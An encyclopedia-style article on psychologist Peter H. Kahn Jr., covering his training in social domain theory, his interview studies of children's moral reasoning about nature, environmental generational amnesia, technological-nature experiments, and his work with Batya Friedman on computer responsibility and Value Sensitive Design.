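# Peter H. Kahn Jr.: from moral development research to human-robot interaction

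## Kahn's career and his training in the study of moral judgment

Peter H. Kahn Jr. is a psychologist at the University of Washington in Seattle who studies how people, above all children, reason morally about other people, nature, computers and robots. He trained in the 1980s in a branch of developmental psychology in which researchers ask children whether an act is wrong and then question them about their reasons. Over the following decades he used this kind of interview to ask about new subjects, including a polluted waterway, a robot dog and a humanoid robot called Robovie. Much of this work concerns moral standing, which a thing has if it can itself be wronged. Kahn's interviews measure whether people grant moral standing to a tree or a robot, but they can't settle the philosophical question of whether it has that standing.

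### Education and posts

Kahn came to university late, after several years of manual work. According to a 2014 University of Washington profile, he left school at 13 in the San Francisco Bay Area to work as a carpenter. From 16 to 20 he lived on a 670-acre communal cattle ranch, five hours' drive north of San Francisco, and guided people into the wilderness on horseback, sometimes riding for a week without coming to a fence. He traces many of his research interests to those years and still belongs to the ranch community. He says its younger members have changed their idea of how much space a healthy life needs. He concludes from this that people get used to crowded and degraded places, but that "just because we adapt doesn't mean we do well", a point that recurs throughout his later work on nature.

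At 20, Kahn went to farrier school in Bozeman, Montana, and then worked as a farrier to pay his way through Santa Rosa Junior College. He transferred to the University of California, Berkeley, where he earned a bachelor's degree in English in 1981. He stayed there to study social and moral development, earning a master's in 1984 and a doctorate in 1988. An older biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Peter H. Kahn, Jr*, lists the master's as being in education and the doctorate in educational psychology, specializing in human development.

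Kahn was at the University of Houston when he published his 1992 papers. He later joined the psychology department at the University of Washington. While an associate professor there, he also had an adjunct post in the Information School and co-directed the Mina Institute in Covelo, California, which promotes an ethical approach to the human relationship with nature and technology. In 2014 he added a post in the School of Environmental and Forest Sciences, partly for the chance to argue that conservation matters for people as well as ecosystems, because nobody can interact with nature that has disappeared.

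He still holds both posts. The University of Washington's 2026 psychology faculty list gives his position as professor in the developmental area. The university's *Peter Kahn* page shows two courses at the environmental school, one on society and sustainable environments and one on ecopsychology, the study of the psychological ties between people and the natural world. He is not accepting graduate students for 2027–28 admissions.

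Kahn also directs the Human Interaction With Nature and Technological Systems Laboratory, or HINTS. The lab studies the psychological effects of two world trends, the rapid degradation of the natural world and the growth of technology in computing power and reach. Kahn connects these trends through the question of adaptation. On his university page, he grants that people will adapt to both but denies that this is reassuring. He writes that an African elephant can adapt to a zoo enclosure the size of a parking lot without flourishing there. Some of the lab's research involves both trends, examining technologies that stand in for nature, such as robot pets and screens that show a live outdoor view.

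Two other affiliations show the breadth of his readership. *Peter Kahn*, a page on the website of Mesa Refuge, a Californian writers' retreat where he stayed in 2001, lists him as editor-in-chief of the journal *Ecopsychology* and author of five MIT Press books. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts concerned with military robots, also lists him. The publications on ICRAC's *Peter Kahn* page include no work on weapons, but a prize-winning 2012 conference paper listed there examines whether people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for harm it causes.

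### Moral rules and conventions

The theory behind Kahn's interviews came out of a disagreement about how children understand rules. Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading figure in the field from the 1960s, held that moral reasoning develops in stages. He thought that children between about two and a half and six understand wrong acts only as acts that adults punish, and that people learn to separate moral principles from their society's customs and laws only much later. His theory therefore implies that a small child sees no difference in kind between a rule against hitting and a rule about clothes.

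Elliot Turiel began graduate work at Yale in 1960 with Kohlberg as his first adviser. As he and Larry Nucci recount (Nucci and Turiel, in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, 2009), he set out to study the step from Kohlberg's fourth stage to the fifth, at which people were supposed to start telling morality and convention apart. He found that children as young as four already drew this distinction, so the step could not consist in learning it.

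Turiel's alternative, social domain theory, holds that children develop separate kinds of social knowledge side by side, each from its own kind of experience. The moral domain covers harm, fairness and rights. The conventional domain covers the local arrangements that let a group run smoothly, and the personal domain covers matters that children regard as their own business. A child who sees one classmate hit another can see the pain and, on Turiel's account, can work out from it that people ought not to hit. But a child can't work out that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong just from seeing a classmate do it, without knowing what the school expects.

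The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test that Turiel built to show this. The researcher tells a child a short story about a transgression and asks whether the act was wrong. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. Finally, the child explains their answers. Turiel classed a judgment as moral if the child held that the act was wrong regardless of what authorities said or where it happened, and he expected the child to explain such a judgment by harm, justice or rights. He classed it as conventional if the child thought a change of rule or place would make the act acceptable.

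From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, researchers ran this test many times, and the results strongly supported Turiel. Most children distinguished the two kinds of transgression by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. This refuted Kohlberg's view that young children see all rules as alike.

Turiel took up a chair in Berkeley's school of education in 1980 and headed its division of educational psychology from 1986 to 1992 (career summary in Killen, *SRCD Oral History Interview*). Kahn completed his doctorate in educational psychology at Berkeley in 1988, when the approach was at its most productive. Their connection lasted at least until 2017, when a volume Turiel co-edited included a chapter by Kahn and Solace Shen on how people classify social robots.

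### Objections from other cultures and from adult wrongs

The year before Kahn finished, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues published the first influential attack on the theory. They compared orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog. The Hindus also condemned an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death, and a widow who ate fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong in either case. The Hindus' answers to Shweder's questions classed these judgments as moral, although nobody seemed to suffer harm or injustice in either case. The Hindus treated almost nothing as mere convention.

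Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Hindus believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation, and that eating fish would increase the widow's sexual appetite and might lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. Given those beliefs, the acts do harm someone, so the Hindus were applying the same idea of morality as everyone else.

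This is a good reply, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can nearly always find a believed harm somewhere. In a 1993 study in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people about acts such as a family eating its own dog after a car had killed it, and asked whether anyone was hurt. Many participants moralised such acts even when they said no one was hurt. Poorer people did so more than richer people in all three cities, and social class had a larger effect than place. Social domain theorists object that Haidt asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, which they reject as a sign of a moral judgment because people also punish breaches of convention. He also left out the question about authority. More recent studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues, in 2016 and 2020, kept close to Turiel's questions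 and still found the moral pattern for acts that participants called harmless. The encyclopedia concludes that the cross-cultural question remains open, and that the two studies that avoid the older faults of method do count against Turiel.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, challenged the theory by looking for harmful acts that people fail to treat as wrong everywhere and under any authority, whereas Shweder had looked for harmless acts that people moralise. They pointed out that nearly all earlier evidence came from schoolyard harms, such as pulling hair or pushing someone off a swing. Researchers had used such stories even with imprisoned psychopathic murderers. In an online survey, Kelly and colleagues asked 1,635 people about wrongs committed by adults. In one pair of stories, an officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes,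 in one case on a cargo ship 300 years ago and in the other on an American cargo ship in 2004. Another pair covers slavery in ancient Greece and Rome and slavery in the American South, and others vary whether someone in authority has allowed the act. Each participant saw a single pair, said whether the act was all right, and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9.

These harms did not produce the same pattern of judgments as schoolyard harms, which is awkward for a theory that harm reliably triggers a judgment independent of time, place and authority. Critics have challenged the study's methods and analysis, as well as those of a later study by Daniel Fessler and colleagues with similar results, and the dispute continues. One weakness in the design is that a person who says whipping was acceptable in 1700 may be excusing a man who knew no better, without judging whether whipping itself was wrong.

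Four-year-olds do react differently to hitting than to wearing pyjamas to school, and that finding stands despite these criticisms. The critics have cast doubt on the broader claim that the test identifies moral judgments in general, among adults and in every society.

### The interview and Kahn's three conditions

Kahn's main research tool is the structural-developmental interview, a semi-structured format in which the interviewer asks every participant the same core questions and follows up on the answers. The interviewer asks for a judgment, then for the reasons behind it, and then tests whether the judgment holds when the circumstances change or someone else disagrees. The researcher looks for the structure of the reasoning and compares it across ages.

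Nucci and Turiel's own interviews show what follow-up questions add. In one of their stories, a bus passenger drops a ten-dollar bill without noticing, and a child who is exactly ten dollars short for an outing with friends sees it fall. Eight-year-olds generally said that keeping the money would be stealing. More than half of the 14-year-olds said that the child had a right to keep it, and one remarked that "it is a free country". By 16 or 17, most again said that keeping it was wrong, so a yes-or-no question would not have distinguished the oldest from the youngest. The follow-ups did, by bringing out complications that the eight-year-olds had not seen. When the interviewer suggested to a 17-year-old that the girl in the story had a choice, and so perhaps a right, the teenager answered that keeping the money was different from breaking into a house but was still theft, because the girl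 knew who had dropped it.

Reasons matter even more when the moral judgment is not about a person. Suppose two children both say it is wrong to kick a robot dog. One explains that the owner paid a lot for it, and the other that the dog would be hurt. Only the second child has granted the dog any moral standing.

Kahn adapted Turiel's criteria into three conditions for counting an answer as a moral judgment. The judgment must be prescriptive, meaning it concerns what people ought or ought not to do rather than what they like. It must generalise, so that the person applies it to people elsewhere whose customs differ. And the person must justify it by appeal to welfare, fairness or justice. In *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995), Kahn and his collaborator Batya Friedman applied all three conditions to children's answers about polluting a waterway.

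Kahn's test requires all three conditions together, so its mistakes should mostly be failures to recognize moral judgments. A person who condemned a widow's meal solely on grounds of sacred tradition would fail the third condition, however serious the condemnation. Someone who thought whipping was wrong today but acceptable in 1700 could fail the second. If Shweder or Kelly and colleagues are right, then, the test misses some moral judgments. The objections to Turiel cast less doubt on its positive results. When a child says that polluting a river is wrong because of the harm, and is wrong even where everyone does it, few of the critics would deny that the child has made a moral judgment.

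Such a result does not establish whether the judgment is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a distinction from William Frankena: "moral" can mean the opposite of either "immoral" or "non-moral", the second of which separates moral judgments from, for example, legal or aesthetic ones. Turiel's test and Kahn's conditions address only this second contrast. The encyclopedia adds that researchers in this tradition sometimes show that a judgment is moral in kind and then write as if they had shown it to be correct. This mistake is easy to make with robots. A child's judgment that it is wrong to shut a robot in a closet can meet all three conditions even if the child is mistaken about the robot.

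### What is required and what is merely good

Kahn's early research examined the distinction between obligatory and discretionary moral acts. A person does wrong by failing to perform an obligatory act, whereas a discretionary act is good but not required. Philosophers call the more demanding discretionary acts supererogatory. Kohlberg's stages and Turiel's early studies had both concentrated on prohibitions, where this distinction is hardly apparent.

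For "Children's Obligatory and Discretionary Moral Judgments" (*Child Development*, 1992), Kahn interviewed 72 children in grades 2, 5 and 8, roughly ages seven to fourteen. In his stories, a person either gave someone money for food or refrained from stealing such money, at either low or high cost to themselves. For each of the four combinations, Kahn asked whether the act was required or only good. Giving usually costs more than not stealing, so a child who calls giving optional might be responding to the cost or to the difference between helping and not harming. Comparing the two acts at the same level of cost can separate these explanations.

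Later researchers cite the study mainly for its findings on discretionary moral acts. In *From Interest to Obligation*, Dahl and Paulus cite it for the point that people regard some altruistic acts as morally good but not required, and others, such as saving a life, as obligatory. The distinction gave Kahn a more precise way to assess moral judgments in his later work, since saying that it would be kind to comfort a robot grants the robot less moral standing than saying that one has to.

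In Nucci and Turiel's study, nearly everyone said that a child should stop for an injured child when the child gave up nothing by stopping. When helping clashed with something else that the child or another person needed or wanted, the 14-year-olds were less than half as likely as the youngest and oldest groups to see an obligation. *Does Distance Matter*, a 2024 study of how physical and social distance affect duties to help, likewise found that younger children applied the duty to help more broadly than older ones. Earlier work cited in the study found that young children say no to some obligation questions, for instance about a stranger who does not know that anyone needs help, and that four-year-olds can tell what a person has to do from what that person likes to do. These findings count against the possibility that young children just say yes to adults or misunderstand the words "have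 to".

Young children also seem to rank obligatory and optional good acts in the opposite order from adults. Umang Khan (2023), a different researcher with a nearly identical surname, and three co-authors ran three studies with 796 participants. Adults thought better of people who went beyond their duty, while children preferred people who did what they had to, even though they agreed that the optional acts were optional. *Going Above and Beyond*, Khan's plain-language account, gives the children's ages as five to eight and describes characters who, for example, tell the truth or shovel a neighbour's driveway. To rule out a difference between the acts themselves, the researchers also compared a character who shovelled the driveway because a parent said to with one who did it unprompted. The children still preferred the first, though the older ones leaned slightly more towards the volunteer.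 But a duty created by a parent's order depends on authority, which marks a convention in Turiel's scheme. Some of the children may therefore have been praising obedience, which weakens the comparison. The children also put duty first in the truth-telling stories, which do not have this problem.

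## Nature as an object of moral concern

In the early 1990s Kahn began to use Turiel's kind of interview to ask about rivers, air and forests. He wanted to know whether children start out with a deep connection to nature that modern society severs, or whether the connection comes later, if at all, as their moral reasoning matures. *The Human Relationship with Nature* (Kahn, 1999), the first of his five books with MIT Press, collects eight years of this work, with interviews of children, young adults and parents in places as different as inner-city Houston and a remote village in the Brazilian Amazon.

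### Polluting a river, and for whose sake

In Houston, Kahn and Friedman interviewed 72 children from poor Black families in grades 1, 3 and 5, with average ages from about seven and a half to eleven. They asked what the children knew about environmental problems, whether they discussed them at home and whether they did anything to help. They then asked about polluting a waterway, which most of the children judged to be a violation of a moral obligation.

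Kahn and his colleagues then adapted the study for 44 fifth graders, with an average age of nearly 14, in urban and rural parts of the Brazilian Amazon. According to the University of Washington's summary, these children believed throwing garbage into the Rio Negro harmed birds, insects, the view and the people along the river, and they too thought it morally wrong. In Lisbon, Kahn and Orlando Lourenço questioned 120 people, from fifth graders to university students, and found concern about environmental problems at every age.

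Most children condemned the pollution, so their reasons are more informative than their verdicts. One Houston child said it was not all right to throw garbage in the river because homeless people drink from it and could die. This reasoning is anthropocentric because it appeals to human interests, and the river matters because people drink from it. Another child objected that "fishes, they want to live freely, just like we live freely". This reasoning is biocentric because it appeals to the moral standing of nature itself. Both children's judgments could meet all three of Kahn's conditions for a moral judgment, but only the second child thinks the pollution wrongs the fish.

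In *Children, Nature and Moral Development*, Kahn (2007) describes two ways in which children reach biocentric conclusions. In isomorphic reasoning, a child finds the same feature in animals and people, such as a wish to live freely, and concludes that both deserve the same protection. Transmorphic reasoning also considers differences. One fifth grader said that fish have no noses but breathe in their own way, and have eyes and mouths as people do, so they need the same respect as people. Kahn regards this as a developmental advance because the child looks past appearance to what the body parts do.

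*In the orchard* (Severson and Kahn, 2010) reports that about 4% of children across the earlier studies reasoned biocentrically, with little sign of such reasoning before the age of ten to twelve. Nearly all the other reasons children gave concerned people's health, interests or enjoyment of the view. The Amazonian children were no more biocentric than the Houston children, although they were older on average and many lived much closer to the land.

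The 4% figure fits badly with what other researchers had seen in younger children. The psychologist Gene Myers spent a year watching three- to six-year-olds with the animals in their preschool, and one four-year-old girl told him it was wrong to squish a spider "because it has to have its freedom". Severson and Kahn suspected that the river question had kept the number low. People live beside rivers and drink from them, so a child who cares about both the fish and the people may give the obvious human reason and stop there.

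### A story with no people in it

Charles Helwig suggested a way round this problem. In Severson and Kahn's story, aliens come to an Earth with no humans. They dislike the wild animals and kill them all, and they also harm the pets, orchards and forests. After each harm, the interviewer asks the child whether it was all right and why. Nobody is left to drink the water or enjoy the view, so a child who still objects can't be defending human interests.

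Severson and Kahn put these questions to 40 second and fifth graders in Washington State who lived on or beside the orchards where their parents worked. Between 75% and 87% of the children condemned each harm, and they objected most often to harming forests. For comparison, the researchers also asked a question in the older form, about pouring leftover pesticide into an irrigation ditch. Of the 36 children who condemned both the ditch-pouring and at least some of the aliens' acts, 92% appealed to nature's intrinsic value when discussing the aliens and 6% when discussing the ditch. Appeals to justice for nature, meaning its rights, freedom or fair treatment, were also more common for the aliens (39%) than for the ditch (3%). About 87% of the children gave people's physical welfare as a reason for protecting the ditch.

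In the comparison, the farm workers' children answered much like the Houston children when the question involved people, which also counters the suspicion that they are unusually attached to nature. About a third of the children who objected to harming pets or wild animals appealed to justice, but almost none did so for trees, which they defended as living things that ought to go on living. Fifth graders appealed to justice more often than second graders, while both ages appealed to intrinsic value equally often.

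So children as young as seven can grant moral standing to nature. It is much harder to tell from this story how much weight they give it, because nobody in the story has to give anything up to spare the animals. The children's answers about their own orchards suggest that the weight may be small. All 40 said it was wrong to expose someone to pesticides, yet 84% accepted spraying where they lived. Their reasons were that they stayed indoors during it, that it helped the trees or that it paid their parents' wages. Most said that pesticides harm insects, but only 38% of those children said that this mattered to them.

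The story may also inflate the count of biocentric reasons. It gave children four chances to offer one, while the ditch question gave them only one chance, and once the people are gone, a child who feels that killing is bad has few other reasons to give. Severson and Kahn add that children often reason better in make-believe settings than in ordinary ones. They also note that the count could be too low, because some children may have pictured the aliens as people and kept thinking about human interests.

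Jarrett (2011), in *Children's moral judgments about environmental harm*, describes a study in which Karen Hussar and Jared Horvath found that many young children in the northeastern United States gave biocentric reasons. Hussar and Horvath speculated that growing attention to environmental initiatives might explain the contrast with the 1990s. They may be right, but the orchard children switched from one kind of reason to the other within a half-hour interview, so comparing children across decades requires asking the same questions at both dates.

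### Environmental generational amnesia

Kahn was living in Houston when he did his first nature interviews, and he often woke to an overpowering smell of oil refineries. In the University of Washington's *World gets bleaker for our children, contends psychologist*, he recalls that children who woke to the same smell often told him Houston had no pollution. Kahn recounts in *Environmental Amnesia* that two-thirds of the children said they knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain it well, but significantly fewer believed that Houston had the problem.

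From this he developed the idea of environmental generational amnesia. As Kahn (2026) defines it in *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, each generation takes the natural world of its childhood as normal, so as environmental damage accumulates, each accepts a poorer world as normal. The word "amnesia" is a little misleading, because the standard of comparison is lost between generations rather than forgotten by any one person.

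Kahn told Down To Earth, in *Environmental amnesia is constricting our intellect*, that even when people learn about environmental problems, they still judge them against what seemed normal in childhood. This is a stronger claim than that people are ignorant of the past, since a history lesson should correct someone who didn't know that a bare hillside was once a forest. In *Reflections on*, Kahn (2026) uses the same point to distinguish his idea from two better-known ones, Jared Diamond's "landscape amnesia" and Daniel Pauly's "shifting baseline syndrome". On his reading, both allow that historical records and present knowledge can correct the error. He thinks the childhood standard is harder to change because, as the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued, children build their basic understanding of the world from whatever they find around them.

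The Houston interviews don't show which of these explanations is correct. A child who has lived in only one city and has never heard anyone call it polluted would give the same answers out of ignorance. Habituation would also produce them. Kahn cites research from 1982 in which people who had lived with air pollution for a long time noticed it less, and this can happen to someone who moved to a polluted city as an adult.

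Kahn's 2007 article proposes three lines of research. One would separate what children know from experience from what they have learned by rote at school. Another would use historical records from places such as the Scottish Highlands, which were once thickly wooded. According to one writer Kahn cites, people there now have almost no conception of a forest. A third would look for the effect across cultures, and Kahn expects to find it in all of them. The Scottish case and the cross-cultural search would not show whether Kahn is right, because ignorance of the past is also found everywhere and could explain the same findings. A better test would give people from degraded and healthy places the same accurate history and ask them some months later what a healthy river looks like. If Kahn is right, the two groups should still differ, and where someone lived at six should predict their answer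 better than where they lived at thirty. Kahn describes the existing evidence as "still modest", though consistent across different environments and cultures.

*Children and Nature* (2002), which Kahn edited with the social ecologist Stephen Kellert, set this idea beside other research on childhood. In his own chapter, *Children's Affiliations with Nature*, Kahn (2002) drew on five interview studies to present generational amnesia as one of the most pressing problems of the age. In another chapter, the naturalist Robert Pyle described asking audiences to recall a childhood spot where they built forts or caught creatures. Most people remember one, but very few could go back and find it intact. Pyle's listeners find this loss distressing because they knew the place before it changed, whereas on Kahn's account their grandchildren will not notice that anything is missing.

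### Adapting and flourishing

In *Adaptation and the Future of Human Life*, a chapter of his book *Technological Nature*, Kahn (2011) considers how accepting a poorer natural world might harm people. He responds to those who say that humans have always adapted and will be fine.

1. People need rich contact with nature to be physically and psychologically well, and they are destroying the nature that makes such contact possible.
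2. They will adapt to the loss, since the alternative is extinction.
3. To adapt is only to adjust to one's surroundings, and an adjustment can help, harm or do neither. Newcomers to Los Angeles stop noticing the dirty air, which goes on damaging their health.
4. Some harms consist in missing a good that one could have had. An adult who grew up without music may not care for it and has still lost something. Kahn calls these harms of unfulfilled flourishing.
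5. People often fail to notice such harms, because each generation takes its own surroundings as normal.
6. The harms might disappear if humans evolved into a species with different needs, as some wolves became dogs. But that could take 500 generations or more, and the losses in the meantime would be too great to accept.

The ability to adapt therefore does not guarantee a good life. On his university page, Kahn gives the example of an elephant in a small enclosure and adds that everyone could adapt to living in San Quentin, the California prison, without doing well there.

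The elephant and the prison make the third premise hard to deny, but they give little support to the first. A prisoner loses freedom, family and safety along with the open air, so the misery of prison is poor evidence about nature in particular. The argument also needs some way to tell which missed goods count as harms, since every life leaves out most of what a person could enjoy. Kahn's example of a river pool shows the difficulty. Reaching the pool took a long scramble over rocks until people built a quick trail to it. Kahn argues that the trail harms everyone who now misses the experience of leaving human settlement behind and returning to it. But small children and others who could never have managed the scramble can now swim there, and the concept of unfulfilled flourishing gives as much reason to count their gain as to count the loss Kahn describes.

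### A window, a screen and a blank wall

Kahn tested the first premise with experiments on what he calls technological nature. In *The Human Relation With Nature and Technological Nature*, Kahn, Severson and Ruckert (2009) define this as technology that mediates, augments or simulates the natural world, such as wildlife films, webcams and robot pets. If a live picture of a forest did people as much good as the forest, the loss of actual nature would matter less to human well-being.

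In *A Plasma Display Window?*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008) compared a window view of nature with a live video of it. In a university office, 30 people sat by a glass window, 30 had a plasma screen in its place showing essentially the same view in high definition, and 30 had a blank wall. According to a summary of the study by the Center for Health Design (2015), the 90 participants, all undergraduates, worked through four tasks, such as proofreading and thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, with a five-minute wait before and after. Hearing the instructions for each activity raised their heart rates slightly, and the researchers measured how fast the rate fell over the next 60 seconds.

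Heart rates fell faster beside the window than beside the wall, but no faster beside the screen than beside the wall. Participants were as likely to look at the screen as at the window, but they spent longer looking at the window, and the longer they looked at it, the faster their heart rates tended to fall. Time spent looking at the screen was not related to how fast heart rates fell.

The design has some weaknesses. Moving the screen in and out took so much work that the researchers ran all the screen sessions in the first five weeks and all the window sessions in the next five, so they could not assign people to the three groups fully at random. They split the blank-wall group evenly between the two periods, which guards against some differences between early and late participants. Only the glass window let in daylight, which may itself be restorative, though variation in the amount of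 light made no significant difference to recovery. With 30 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the screen. It supports the modest conclusion that a real view helped in the first minute after mild stress, while a good screen of that period gave no measurable help.

A technologist can reply that the screen was not good enough, because it was flat and lacked parallax, the way near objects shift against far ones when a viewer moves. Kahn accepts this up to a point, and says that each new technology should face its own test. He also wants the tests to measure more than heart rate. He and his colleagues have been compiling a list of interaction patterns, which are recurring ways that people engage with nature, such as walking a winding path, sheltering under a tree from a storm or being recognised by a wild animal. Each pattern can take many forms. The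 list is modelled on the work of the architect Christopher Alexander, who with his colleagues described 253 patterns that make buildings good to live in. Researchers could then ask which patterns a given technology lets people carry out.

Kahn admits that these questions are perhaps slightly "rigged" against technology, which makes his reply stronger for some patterns than for others. Better displays could supply parallax, and might someday calm people as well as a window does. But a simulation without harsh weather can't give people the experience of sheltering from it, and a programmed wilderness remains under human control however real it looks. Kahn goes further and believes that technological nature will always give a diminished experience, though his experiments can't establish this because they tested only the technology of their day. He advises people to use technological nature as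 a bonus on top of actual nature and not as a substitute, and this advice holds even if the gap eventually closes.

### The case for wild nature

Kahn's last two MIT Press books, which he edited with the psychotherapist Patricia Hasbach, took up the question of what kind of nature people need. *Ecopsychology* (2012) tried to join a sense of kinship with the living world to science and to modern technological life. *The Rediscovery of the Wild* (2013) argued that parks and pets are not enough, and that people also need nature that is large, untamed and free of human management. (One University of Washington profile gives these two dates the other way round.)

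An earlier study suggests why wildness might matter. Kahn and two colleagues interviewed 120 children, aged 6 to 16, as they left a dark walk-through exhibit at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago, where fruit bats flew within inches of visitors. Most of the children felt some fear. Yet they often preferred the exhibit without a wire barrier, said that it made them more alert, or denied that the feeling was like walking down a dark city street. This is evidence that children can value a little fear of animals, but it does not show that they need it.

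Kahn states his current position in *In Moral Relationship with Nature* (2022). He traces many of the world's problems to people who see themselves as dominating other people and nature. He proposes widening Kohlberg's universal morality to include animals, plants, species, ecosystems and the land itself, which philosophers call ethical extensionism. He supports this proposal with interviews of children and adults, including Black parents in the inner city, and concludes that people need deeper contact with relatively wild nature, even in cities.

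The interviews show that some people already extend morality in this way, and that most seven-year-olds do when asked the right questions. Whether a forest can be wronged is a separate question. Kahn distinguishes the two in *Technological Nature* and warns against inferring what ought to be from what is. He points out that aggression may be part of human nature, but that would not justify killing a neighbour for his property.

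## Computers, responsibility and robot dogs: the work with Batya Friedman

While Kahn was interviewing children about rivers and fish, he was also writing about computers with Batya Friedman, his co-author on the Houston study. Friedman, a computer and information scientist, taught at Colby College in Maine in the mid-1990s. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington and set up a laboratory there. The laboratory's publication list, Value Sensitive Design's *All publications, sorted by year*, includes joint papers by Friedman and Kahn from 1992 to 2009. The earliest concerns moral agency, the capacity to be responsible for what one does. A baby lacks moral agency but still has moral standing, which means it can be wronged.

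### Who answers for a computer's mistakes

In "Human Agency and Responsible Computing" (1992), Friedman and Kahn argued that a computer can't be morally responsible for harm. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises their reasoning. Responsibility requires intentionality, the capacity to have mental states about something, such as a belief that a patient is ill or an intention to treat her. Computers lack it, so they can't be moral agents, and responsibility for what they do stays with the people who design and use them.

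Friedman and Kahn took the premise about computers from the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook for matching symbols. Even if the answers are perfect, the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program, because it too is only manipulating symbols by rule.

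Even if Searle is right, it may be that no person is responsible. A newer entry under the same title, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports, and the investigators found it hard to blame any one person. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that such a "responsibility gap" grows as people lose direct control over what computers do. The 1992 conclusion is therefore more convincing as advice to keep people answerable than as an argument that they always are.

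Friedman and Kahn warned against three practices that make it easier to blame the machine. The first is designing systems that interact with users as a person would. The second is delegating decisions to computers, above all to closed-loop systems, which make and carry out decisions without human oversight. The third is delegating instruction, since a pupil may come to see the program as the teacher and forget the people who chose the lesson. They suggested that designers let users move files and objects directly, without a humanlike go-between. They also favoured systems that only recommend actions, and wanted users to take part in the design.

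For *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian university to find out whether people blame computers. They told the students about a computer that gives a cancer patient too much radiation and another that wrongly rejects a qualified job applicant. Of the students, 79% said computers can make decisions, 45% said computers can have intentions, and 21% consistently blamed the computer for the errors.

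The students' reasons make the last figure less surprising. When they blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Some of the students may have blamed the computer only in the way a driver blames an icy road for a crash, without thinking that the road did anything wrong. At most six of them blamed the computer at all.

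### The dispute about what computers lack

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known answer to Searle's premise. He argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. Many computers already met this standard in 1997, when Dennett wrote about responsibility. He thought responsibility also required higher-order states, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs. Computers did not yet have these, but he saw no reason why they never could. In 2016 Luciano Floridi went further and proposed a condition for responsibility that does not include understanding. He argued that artificial agents can be responsible for harm they help to cause if they are autonomous, interact with their surroundings and learn from doing so.

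The 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several replies. Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that computers may act like moral agents but are "moral zombies", because they feel nothing. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) argue that engineers give a robot its capacities, which deprives it of the autonomy that responsibility requires. Genes and upbringing also give people capacities they did not choose, so Hakli and Mäkelä need a further reason to treat engineering differently. Véliz avoids that difficulty, but she replaces Searle's premise about understanding with one about feeling. According to the entry, there is no definitive argument either way about future computers.

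Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, attribute some agency to computers without settling whether they have minds. They compare a computer to someone who acts for another person, as a lawyer acts for a client. This comparison keeps attention on the people behind the machine, which was Friedman and Kahn's practical aim. That aim does not depend on Searle, because blaming a computer need not reduce the blame people bear. William Bechtel, who thought in 1985 that computers could be responsible for their decisions, still held people responsible for preparing them to make those decisions.

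### Designing for human values

Friedman worked with Kahn and Borning to develop the concern with responsibility into Value Sensitive Design, a general approach to technology that takes account of human values throughout the design process. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* defines a value as whatever people consider important in life, which can include morning tea, but it concentrates on values with moral weight. A system can be easy to use and still violate these moral values. One of the paper's examples is software that catches fraudulent benefit claims by asking applicants many personal questions.

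The approach combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers ask whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study the people concerned through interviews, surveys, experiments and observation. In a technical investigation, they examine how existing features support or hinder a value, or build new features to support it. Findings from one investigation can lead them to revisit another.

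Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues worked this way on web cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser and read on later visits. They began with the concept of informed consent. A user is informed if the browser discloses the likely benefits and harms of a cookie and the user understands them. Consent requires the user to be competent to decide, to act voluntarily and to have a clear opportunity to agree or decline.

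The team then used these five criteria in a technical investigation of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999. Both browsers had improved, for instance by making cookies more visible. But neither explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and both still accepted every cookie by default. Internet Explorer users could refuse third-party cookies, which come from a site other than the one being viewed, only one at a time.

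Next the team redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. Whenever a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest, and the user could click on it to learn more or manage the cookie. While building this, the team ran tests and found a problem that their definition of consent had missed. People who face too many requests stop reading them and accept or refuse automatically. The team therefore added a sixth criterion to the definition, minimal distraction. As with the cookie banners that later spread across the web, a designer can easily meet a duty to ask for consent and still fail this criterion.

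Value Sensitive Design also covers people who never use the technology. The screen in Kahn's office-window experiment displayed a public plaza, including passers-by who did not know a camera was filming them. He and Friedman surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza, and more women than men worried about their privacy. The difference held whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo.

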